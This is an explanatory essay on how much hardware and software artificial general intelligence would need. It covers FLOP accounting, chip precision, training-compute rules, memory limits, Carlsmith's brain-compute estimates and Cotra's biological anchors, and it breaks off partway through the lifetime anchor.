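# What artificial general intelligence demands in hardware and software, and how this compares with spending on narrow systems

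## What the terms mean and how computing demand is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work people do, at about human level or better. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate how much computation and memory such a system would need, and what kind of design. Their estimates range from one graphics card to training runs costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about how intelligence works, and some comes from comparing the costs of different systems, or of different stages in the life of one system.

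A narrow system does one task or one family of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or ranking advertisements. The standard example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a grading scheme for AI systems devised by Morris and colleagues at DeepMind. Under this scheme, AlphaGo is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI", which means it is at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults in a single domain.

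A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many unrelated tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example. Such a model need not amount to AGI, and using a lot of computation to train a model does not make it general-purpose. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) treats training computation above a threshold as a first indicator that a model is general-purpose. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model that only transcribes speech or enlarges images does not count as general-purpose even if its training passes the threshold, and that a model below the threshold can still count if it does enough distinct tasks well.

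### How the definition moves the estimate

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to his paper and add that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Gubrud's definition includes the brain's speed, and some estimates of computing demand still start from that speed. Most later definitions instead describe what the system can do, but they differ on most other points.

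Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must include physical abilities. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which, read literally, includes a lot of physical work such as nursing, cleaning and moving boxes. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, deliberately leave out motor skill and touch so that they measure only mental abilities. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that a definition limited to cognitive tasks is not general, since it excludes abilities such as walking. They cite a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

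A robot working in a kitchen has to react within a fraction of a second, so its hardware must reach a certain speed even if the task takes little total calculation. Training is also harder. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) points out that a robot's actions change its surroundings, and that programmers can't restart the real world without limit as they can a game of chess or Go. Barak leaves robotics out of his own calculations and considers only jobs that people can do remotely.

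Definitions of AGI also differ in whose ability the machine has to match. Hendrycks and colleagues use a single well-educated adult as the standard. They split cognition into ten domains, weight each at 10 percent, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that beat the median of that sample on all ten faculties would be far less capable than one that reached the 99th percentile on all ten. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a still more demanding definition, under which the AI must outdo "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill, and so surpass the experts in every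 field.

These choices can determine whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives an example. The systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested fail the well-educated-adult standard because it requires them to match such an adult in every domain, and they are very strong in knowledge but have a gap in memory.

Meeting a stricter definition of AGI probably takes far more computing than it appears to. Suppose a job takes twenty steps and one wrong step ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish 36 percent of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 82 percent. That improvement requires a fivefold cut in the error rate, and Barak's rule of thumb is that cutting errors by some factor takes more than that factor in extra scale. He calls his calculations very rough,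 so the exact exponent is unreliable, but the direction is hard to dispute. A system that can hold down a job can therefore need far more computing than one that does most of the job.

Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish between a system that can already do the tasks and one that can learn to do them. A system that learns a trade after its release does part of its learning during use, so an estimate of the computation for its initial training leaves that part out.

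A very broad definition of intelligence can make its computing demand impossible to estimate. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no finite resources could produce strong ability across so many environments, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem doesn't quite fit, because it treats all problems alike, while Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. But the ideal agent by their measure is uncomputable, so any estimate of computing demand has to be for an agent that falls short of it.

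### Operations, speed and precision

Estimates of computing demand count floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. People often write "FLOPS" for both the amount and the rate, which has caused much confusion. "Compute" is the general word for calculation, whether available or used.

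How long an operation takes depends partly on how many bits the computer uses to store each number. It can use 32, or store the number more coarsely in 16, 8 or 4. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Neural networks work well even with coarse numbers. Much of the past decade's gain in chip speed came from using fewer bits, and there is little room to go below 4.

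A chip's speed is meaningful only when its precision is also given. NVIDIA lists the H100, a 2022 data-centre chip and the most common reference chip, at 3,958 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 16-bit numbers. In a footnote to the data sheet, NVIDIA states that both speeds are half as high without "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips parameters equal to zero. Ordinary ("dense") arithmetic therefore runs at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit and about 989 trillion in 16-bit. Because 1,979 trillion is both the dense 8-bit speed and the sparse 16-bit speed, a reader who confuses the two will be off by a factor of two.

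To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100s. Training figures often use 16-bit speed instead. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will reach 2 × 10²² 16-bit FLOP/s, which equals about 20 million H100s running in 16-bit. Dividing that figure by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed, would wrongly give about 10 million.

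### Training, running, and where the 6 comes from

A neural network consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that are adjusted during training. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts the next token, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

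For the standard kind of language model, a transformer, one rule gives the cost of training to a fair approximation:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates a model's computing demand by counting operations per parameter. When a token passes through the model, the chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total. These are two operations, and inference requires only this pass, so running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

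Training also needs a backward pass, which takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains why. At each layer, the program has to work out how the error depends on that layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can do the same for the layer before. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. The two operations of the forward pass and the four of the backward pass add up to six.

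The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. Attention's share of the computation grows with the length of the text. In a model whose internal vectors have about 8,000 entries, attention adds about an eighth to the rest of the computation at 8,000 tokens of context, and equals the rest at about 64,000. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, the formula should count only the parameters that a token passes through.

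Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, converts FLOP to training time by dividing by the number of chips and the speed each one actually achieves. If 10,000 H100s sustain 40 percent of their dense 16-bit peak, losing the rest mostly to waiting for data, together they perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and finish in roughly three and a half days. One H100 at the same efficiency would need 96 years.

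This model is modest by current standards. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same 10,000 chips would have needed four years to complete that run.

### Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

At two bytes each, the 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least three chips to run, however fast they are. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce this requirement, because all the parameters must be in memory even if each token uses only a few.

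Other data also takes up memory. A running model saves calculations from the text so far in a key-value cache to avoid repeating them. How To Scale Your Model estimates that this cache takes about 8 gigabytes for one 8,000-token conversation with a mid-sized model. Training needs much more memory because the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. The textbook estimates that these results take 84 terabytes for a batch of four million tokens, which is more than the combined memory of a thousand H100s. Engineers usually store a fraction of them and recalculate the rest, which saves memory but requires more computation.

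Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units, is a separate limit. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes a second. If the example model runs on three of them, each new token requires reading all 200 gigabytes, which takes about 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. With a single user, the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators avoid much of this idle time by serving many users with each read, but Epoch AI still finds that bandwidth often limits inference before compute does.

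The H100-equivalent leaves all of this out, which is a weakness when measuring capacity to run AI. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips by memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP/s. The choice of measure affects estimates of growth. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

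### Five questions in one

The computing demand of AGI can mean either the FLOP/s the finished system uses while it works, which estimates based on the brain's speed address, or the total FLOP used to train it. The two can differ greatly. The 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that trained the example model would be enough to generate six trillion tokens of its output. At the pace of ordinary speech, which Barak puts at about 200 tokens a minute, that is about 57,000 years of talking. The gap also appears in his cost estimates for a hypothetical ten-trillion-parameter model at 2022 prices, which are $50 billion to train it and between $100 and $1,000 an hour to run it in place of one person.

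Memory is a third question, with its own units and its own shortages. The fourth is what design the machine should have. Adding FLOP alone doesn't answer this, because a design that cannot store new memories still can't store them on a faster chip. The last question is how much computing it takes to find the right design. The formula with the 6 in it estimates the computing for one successful run by people who already know what to build. It leaves out the trial models, abandoned ideas and failed runs that came before, which could take more computing than the final run for a machine that nobody yet knows how to build.

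## The view that a computer as fast as the brain is enough

The human brain already does the full range of cognitive work that defines AGI. A computer fast enough to do everything the brain does is therefore fast enough for AGI, provided someone can produce the right software. The argument covers only the speed needed to run the finished system, and the speed it identifies may be well above the minimum. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the task to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder who works out how many bricks do the work of that much steel might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether half as many would be.

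In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye. He assumed the retina's job was to detect edges and movement, and in his experience with robot vision each detection took a computer about 100 calculations. About a million fibres run from the retina to the brain, each carrying signals from its own patch of the visual field, and he allowed ten detections a second for each fibre. That comes to 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations a second for the whole retina. He put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the brain.

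Both steps are questionable. The retina also adapts to changing light, anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when an expected flash fails to come. Scaling by size is only one option, and Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, prefers to scale by the number of neurons, which gives only 10¹² to 10¹³.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain in software depends almost entirely on how much of the biology the computer can leave out. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a model grouping neurons into populations would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Their estimate rises to 10¹⁸ for a model that tracks the electrical pulses of individual neurons, 10²⁵ for the chemistry inside each cell, and 10⁴³ for single molecules. An informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation put the necessary level somewhere between the pulses and the chemistry, a ten-million-fold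 range in computing power. Carlsmith notes that people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample.

### Counting spikes

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. The method is based on the idea that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

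Neurons signal mainly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike travels down a fibre that branches to thousands of other neurons. At each junction, called a synapse, the spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. The firing rate of a typical neuron is less certain. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, but Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the number of synapses by his firing rates gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second.

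In the simplest model, each arrival adds the strength of the synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron, which is one FLOP. Real synapses are messier. The channels that a spike opens take time to close again, for example, and one engineer, Rahul Sarpeshkar, budgets 40 FLOP for that alone. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover this and whatever else he may have missed. The range is then:

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

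The model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. This can take significant computation even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, because a model may have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second whether or not any spikes arrive. With the very simple units of artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, the whole brain requires 10¹³ FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, requires about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

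The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, since nobody knows how the brain learns. Simple rules that strengthen a synapse according to the activity on either side of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and several experts were comfortable with an estimate of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith adds no computation for other forms of signalling, such as hormone-like chemicals and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of these are slower than spikes or reach whole groups of cells at once, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

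The estimates for synapses, firing and learning all range from roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Carlsmith explains, he didn't analyse them independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and checked that allowing up to 100 times as much would cover the more complicated models.

The count also assumes that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. Even at one FLOP per update, that is at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

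### Vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith's functional method, like Moravec's, estimates the computation needed to do the work of one part of the brain and scales up. Neural networks can now predict the spikes that leave the retina, but they need far more computation than Moravec allowed, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaled up, that implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher figure, because the researchers who built these networks aimed for accuracy and had not shown that the networks need to be so large. Image classifiers use similar amounts of computation to process larger images and do much that the retina doesn't.

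Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex, using an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 that needs 10⁹ FLOP per picture. At ten pictures a second, about the rate at which people can recognise them, it uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then supposes that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that classifying images takes up 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls both suppositions "very made-up", and other plausible choices give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

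The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic also erases bits. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the longer work, Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer on the brain's power supply could therefore do about 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, or about 10¹⁹ with the multiplier circuits that chips actually use. This limit may not hold for the brain, since the brain may do nothing that resembles a FLOP, and in theory a machine can do very complicated calculations while erasing hardly any bits. Carlsmith still thinks the brain's work is unlikely to require more than this, partly because several of the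 experts he consulted were confident that it doesn't.

His last method uses the brain's internal communication, since arithmetic units sit idle if data can't reach them. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, had already made such an estimate for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The paper measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a benchmark in which a supercomputer searches a large network by following its links. If each spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain performs between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Sequoia, then the best supercomputer on the benchmark, reached 2.3 × 10¹³, so the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful. In 2015, that much communication cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and Grace expected the price to fall to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. If hardware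 were all that mattered, human-level AI should be replacing well-paid people by then.

The TEPS estimate is only partly independent of the mechanistic method, because it also starts from a count of spikes through synapses and adds only a conversion to FLOP/s. Eight top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. The brain would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s if it had the same ratio, but there is no particular reason why it should. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100, a graphics chip from 2017, and thought the chip's looked at least as good, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less for the brain.

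### One chip's worth of speed, hundreds of chips' worth of memory

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10 percent. The first estimate still allows for a nearly even chance that 10¹⁵ is too little. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

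When Carlsmith wrote, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s took about ten V100s at roughly $10,000 each. A single H100 now reaches that speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. He guesses that 8 bits are precise enough, since synapses don't seem to store their strengths more precisely than that. The table converts each range into H100s at their dense 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain | H100s |
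|---|---|---|
| Spikes, firing and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.005 to 50 |
| Moravec's retina, scaled up in various ways | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 0.0005 to 0.5 |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 5 to 50,000 |
| Image classifier and visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.005 to 150 |
| Communication, by the supercomputers' ratio | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 to 150 |
| Energy ceiling | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | 5,000 to 3.5 million |

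These chip counts make the hardware look more capable than it is. In his spike count, Carlsmith assumes that the machine does no work for silent synapses, but a graphics chip reaches its peak speed on dense blocks of numbers and loses much of that speed when most of the numbers are zero. He also assumes that memory and bandwidth are plentiful.

If the brain's synapses are any guide, a single H100 GPU has far too little memory to match the brain. The simplest way to estimate the brain's memory is to multiply the number of synapses by the bits each one stores. Among the figures Carlsmith collects, a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues found at least 4.7 bits per synapse, while other work suggests about one, or even a quarter. At 4.7 bits, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses hold about 60 to 600 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing that much takes roughly 700 to 7,000 of them. Even at one bit per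 synapse, it would take more than 150.

Moving the data is also a problem, though a smaller one. If the machine must read one byte for each arriving spike, it must read 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second, which is the combined memory bandwidth of 3 to 300 H100s.

Copying an actual brain would take even more memory, because the machine would also have to record which neurons each synapse connects. One estimate from 2007 puts this at 120 bits per synapse, many times what is needed to store the synapse's strength. Izhikevich's simulation of a whole brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step, which took a great deal of extra computation.

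As with speed, these figures show what would be enough. Large groups of neurons often seem to carry the same information, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable, and a digital machine wouldn't need the spare copies. One study found that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions. But the brain's memory looks more like that of a large cluster, and anyone who argues from the brain's speed that one chip is enough should give its memory equal weight.

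### The case for far higher figures

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers arrived at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, an estimate that Carlsmith lists among the highest. Dettmers argued that older estimates had treated the neuron as far too simple. Its dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of its input, do more than pass signals along. They can produce spikes of their own, which amplify the signals in neighbouring branches, and Dettmers compared a single neuron to a small image-recognition network. His calculation was:

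8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (5 branches × 50 dendrites × 5 time steps) ≈ 10²¹

He considered this a lower bound, since it left out learning, glia and the changes in gene activity by which neurons adjust themselves.

The multiplication is flawed because it pairs every synapse with every dendritic branch on the same neuron, though each synapse sits on only one branch. Activity on a distant branch affects a synapse, if at all, only through some combined signal. A model could therefore add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branches, so that the computation for synapses and branches is added rather than multiplied. In Carlsmith's example with 1,000 inputs, summing them all in one place and applying one non-linear step takes 1,010 FLOP, if the non-linear step takes 10. Splitting them among ten branches, each with its own non-linear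 step, takes 1,120. Even with one such step for every input, the total rises only about elevenfold.

This reply also has a gap, because it compares models that process every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's low estimates count computation only for spikes. If the branches need updating every millisecond even when little arrives, they could raise his estimates a hundredfold or more. Eric Jonas, one of the researchers he interviewed, thought active dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to the computation needed for a simple neuron.

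Better evidence for a high figure came from an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith read as a preprint in 2020 and a journal published in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor, NMDA, one hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty seems to come from that receptor rather than from the general detail of the model.

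Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the speed of a million H100s.

This estimate is probably too high. Beniaguev and colleagues say a smaller network might do the same job, so theirs gives only an upper limit on the neuron's complexity. They also aimed to predict the exact timing of spikes, but in many parts of the brain only the average rate may matter. Multiplying by 10¹¹ also inflates the total, because it treats every neuron as a large cortical one. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few synapses. Leaving them out cuts the total about fivefold, which is a small change when estimates differ by factors of a million.

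A more basic objection is that simulating a neuron is different from performing the same computation. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane to do the supercomputer's work. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors switching about 10⁹ times a second, so someone who didn't know how it worked and budgeted one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate its power at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The simulation would take about 200,000 times as much computation as the chip's useful work, and if neurons resemble transistors in this respect, even Carlsmith's middle figure could be far too high.

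The comparison is only partly persuasive, because engineers design transistors so that everything except on and off can be ignored, while the brain evolved without pressure to separate its levels so cleanly. Some of the chemistry that a model leaves out may contribute to the brain's computation. Beniaguev and colleagues propose to help settle the question by trying to teach a single living cortical neuron to classify handwritten digits, a task their seven-layer network could do. Success would be strong evidence that one neuron can compute as much as many artificial ones. Christiano is very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

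On balance, the lower estimates are better supported, as Carlsmith also thinks, though largely because it is easier to show that a given speed is enough than to show that any slower speed would not be. The higher estimates are mostly of the computing power needed to imitate biology in detail, which AGI doesn't require.

None of these estimates makes the software easier to find. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the living worm across a wide range of conditions, and a shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle. Even complete access to a system may not be enough to understand it. In 2017, Jonas and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s in which they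 could observe and alter everything. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

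## The view that training, not running, sets the demand

Engineers can train a neural network to do a task without understanding how intelligence works or how the resulting network works. This approach needs a lot of computation, because a training run takes vastly more FLOP than the finished network uses in a day. On this view, the brain's speed is mainly a clue to how large a network someone will have to train.

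In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Carlsmith wrote his report. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, which in her version means making the economy grow about ten times as fast. This target is close to AGI, though not the same, because she thinks a single model with such an effect would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

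### Model size and training data

Cotra multiplies the model's speed by the amount of experience it needs:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that means reading three or four words. P is the number of parameters, K × P^α is the number of training examples, and H is how many subjective seconds each example lasts.

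Cotra estimates F by taking 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, in line with Carlsmith's estimate, and multiplying by ten, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The result is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the speed of about five H100s in 8-bit arithmetic.

She estimates P from existing networks, which do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process. A model that speaks and reacts at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Together these ranges imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She settles on about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is slightly fewer than the brain's synapses and over a thousand times as many as GPT-3 had. At two bytes each, these parameters would fill 600 terabytes, the combined memory of 7,500 H100s.

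Larger networks need more examples. In one case, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a network of this size needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or two per parameter. If each example lasted one second, training would take about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### Horizon length

H is the horizon length, which Cotra calls her biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI defines it roughly as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback takes a second for someone playing a slot machine but may take ten years for someone starting a company.

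The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token has a very short horizon built into it, because the training program can score each predicted token at once. If the model has to act for an hour before anyone can score it, the same number of scores costs thousands of times as much. Cotra tries this out on a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second:

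3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 2020 prices that was about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts with how slowly networks learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, needed the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading. A transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar work on the job, and she doubts that researchers can write a learning rule efficient enough for that. If they can't, they would have to train a network to learn well, as evolution did with animals. Each attempt in evolution took a generation to test, so the natural first guess for H is months or years.

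Developers can shorten the training for long-range skills in several ways. Human raters can reward a model's actions before the long-term results are known, as a teacher can reward a child for brushing their teeth without waiting for a dental checkup. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then string the steps together. A long-range skill may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples, so that most of the training still uses short tasks.

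The computation needed for training depends heavily on how these effects combine. In one of Cotra's calculations, horizons run from one second to 32 years in tenfold steps, and developers spend a fixed share of the remaining examples at each step. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent, but 4.4 years if it is 20 percent, which means training needs about 150,000 times as much computation. Nobody knew which share was realistic. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious, and that some thought Cotra's horizons were too long.

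The experiments discussed in *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* give her formula some support. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the computation needed still rose as a power of model size, with a similar exponent. But the multiplier varied a lot between environments, so it remains unclear which one applies to AGI.

What models can now do is more telling evidence. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites measurements by the research group METR showing that AI systems can do tasks that take people hours. The retrospective infers that a horizon of seconds is too short for AGI, since models have already passed it. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the examples it learned from. Developers trained these models mostly to predict the next token and to solve problems that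 a program can check quickly. If such training carries over to work lasting hours, training on short horizons can achieve more than Cotra's reasoning about evolution suggested.

### Six anchors

Cotra used three ranges of horizon length and added three other ways of estimating a training requirement from biology. She weighted each of these six "anchors" by her probability that it best describes the minimum needed with 2020 methods.

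| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person's growth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples last 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with horizons of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples last 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples last 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
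| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The medians for the three horizon ranges are somewhat lower than the formula gives with the central values above, because Cotra drew the inputs from wide distributions. Still, the leading supercomputer that analysts project for 2030, running at 40 percent of its peak, would need 40 years to reach the short-horizon median and about 120,000 years to reach the medium-horizon median.

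The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched through compact genomes, not all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so a network specified that compactly would need far fewer training examples. Cotra is sceptical, with good reason. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so by the same logic, a mouse-sized network that learns video games should have cost only two or three million dollars to train. But researchers had tried to build such networks and failed.

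For the evolution anchor, Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm. About 10²¹ nematodes, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds, would use 10⁴¹ FLOP, though later summaries sometimes give higher figures. This looks far too high as an estimate of what engineers need. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation than evolution used in one second, which is far too short a time for evolution to produce a comparable skill. However, the estimate omits the computation a developer would need to simulate an environment, which evolution did not have to do. Cotra expects this to take much less computation than running the model.

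### What it means to pass the lifetime figure

The lifetime anchor takes one line of arithmetic. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, does

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

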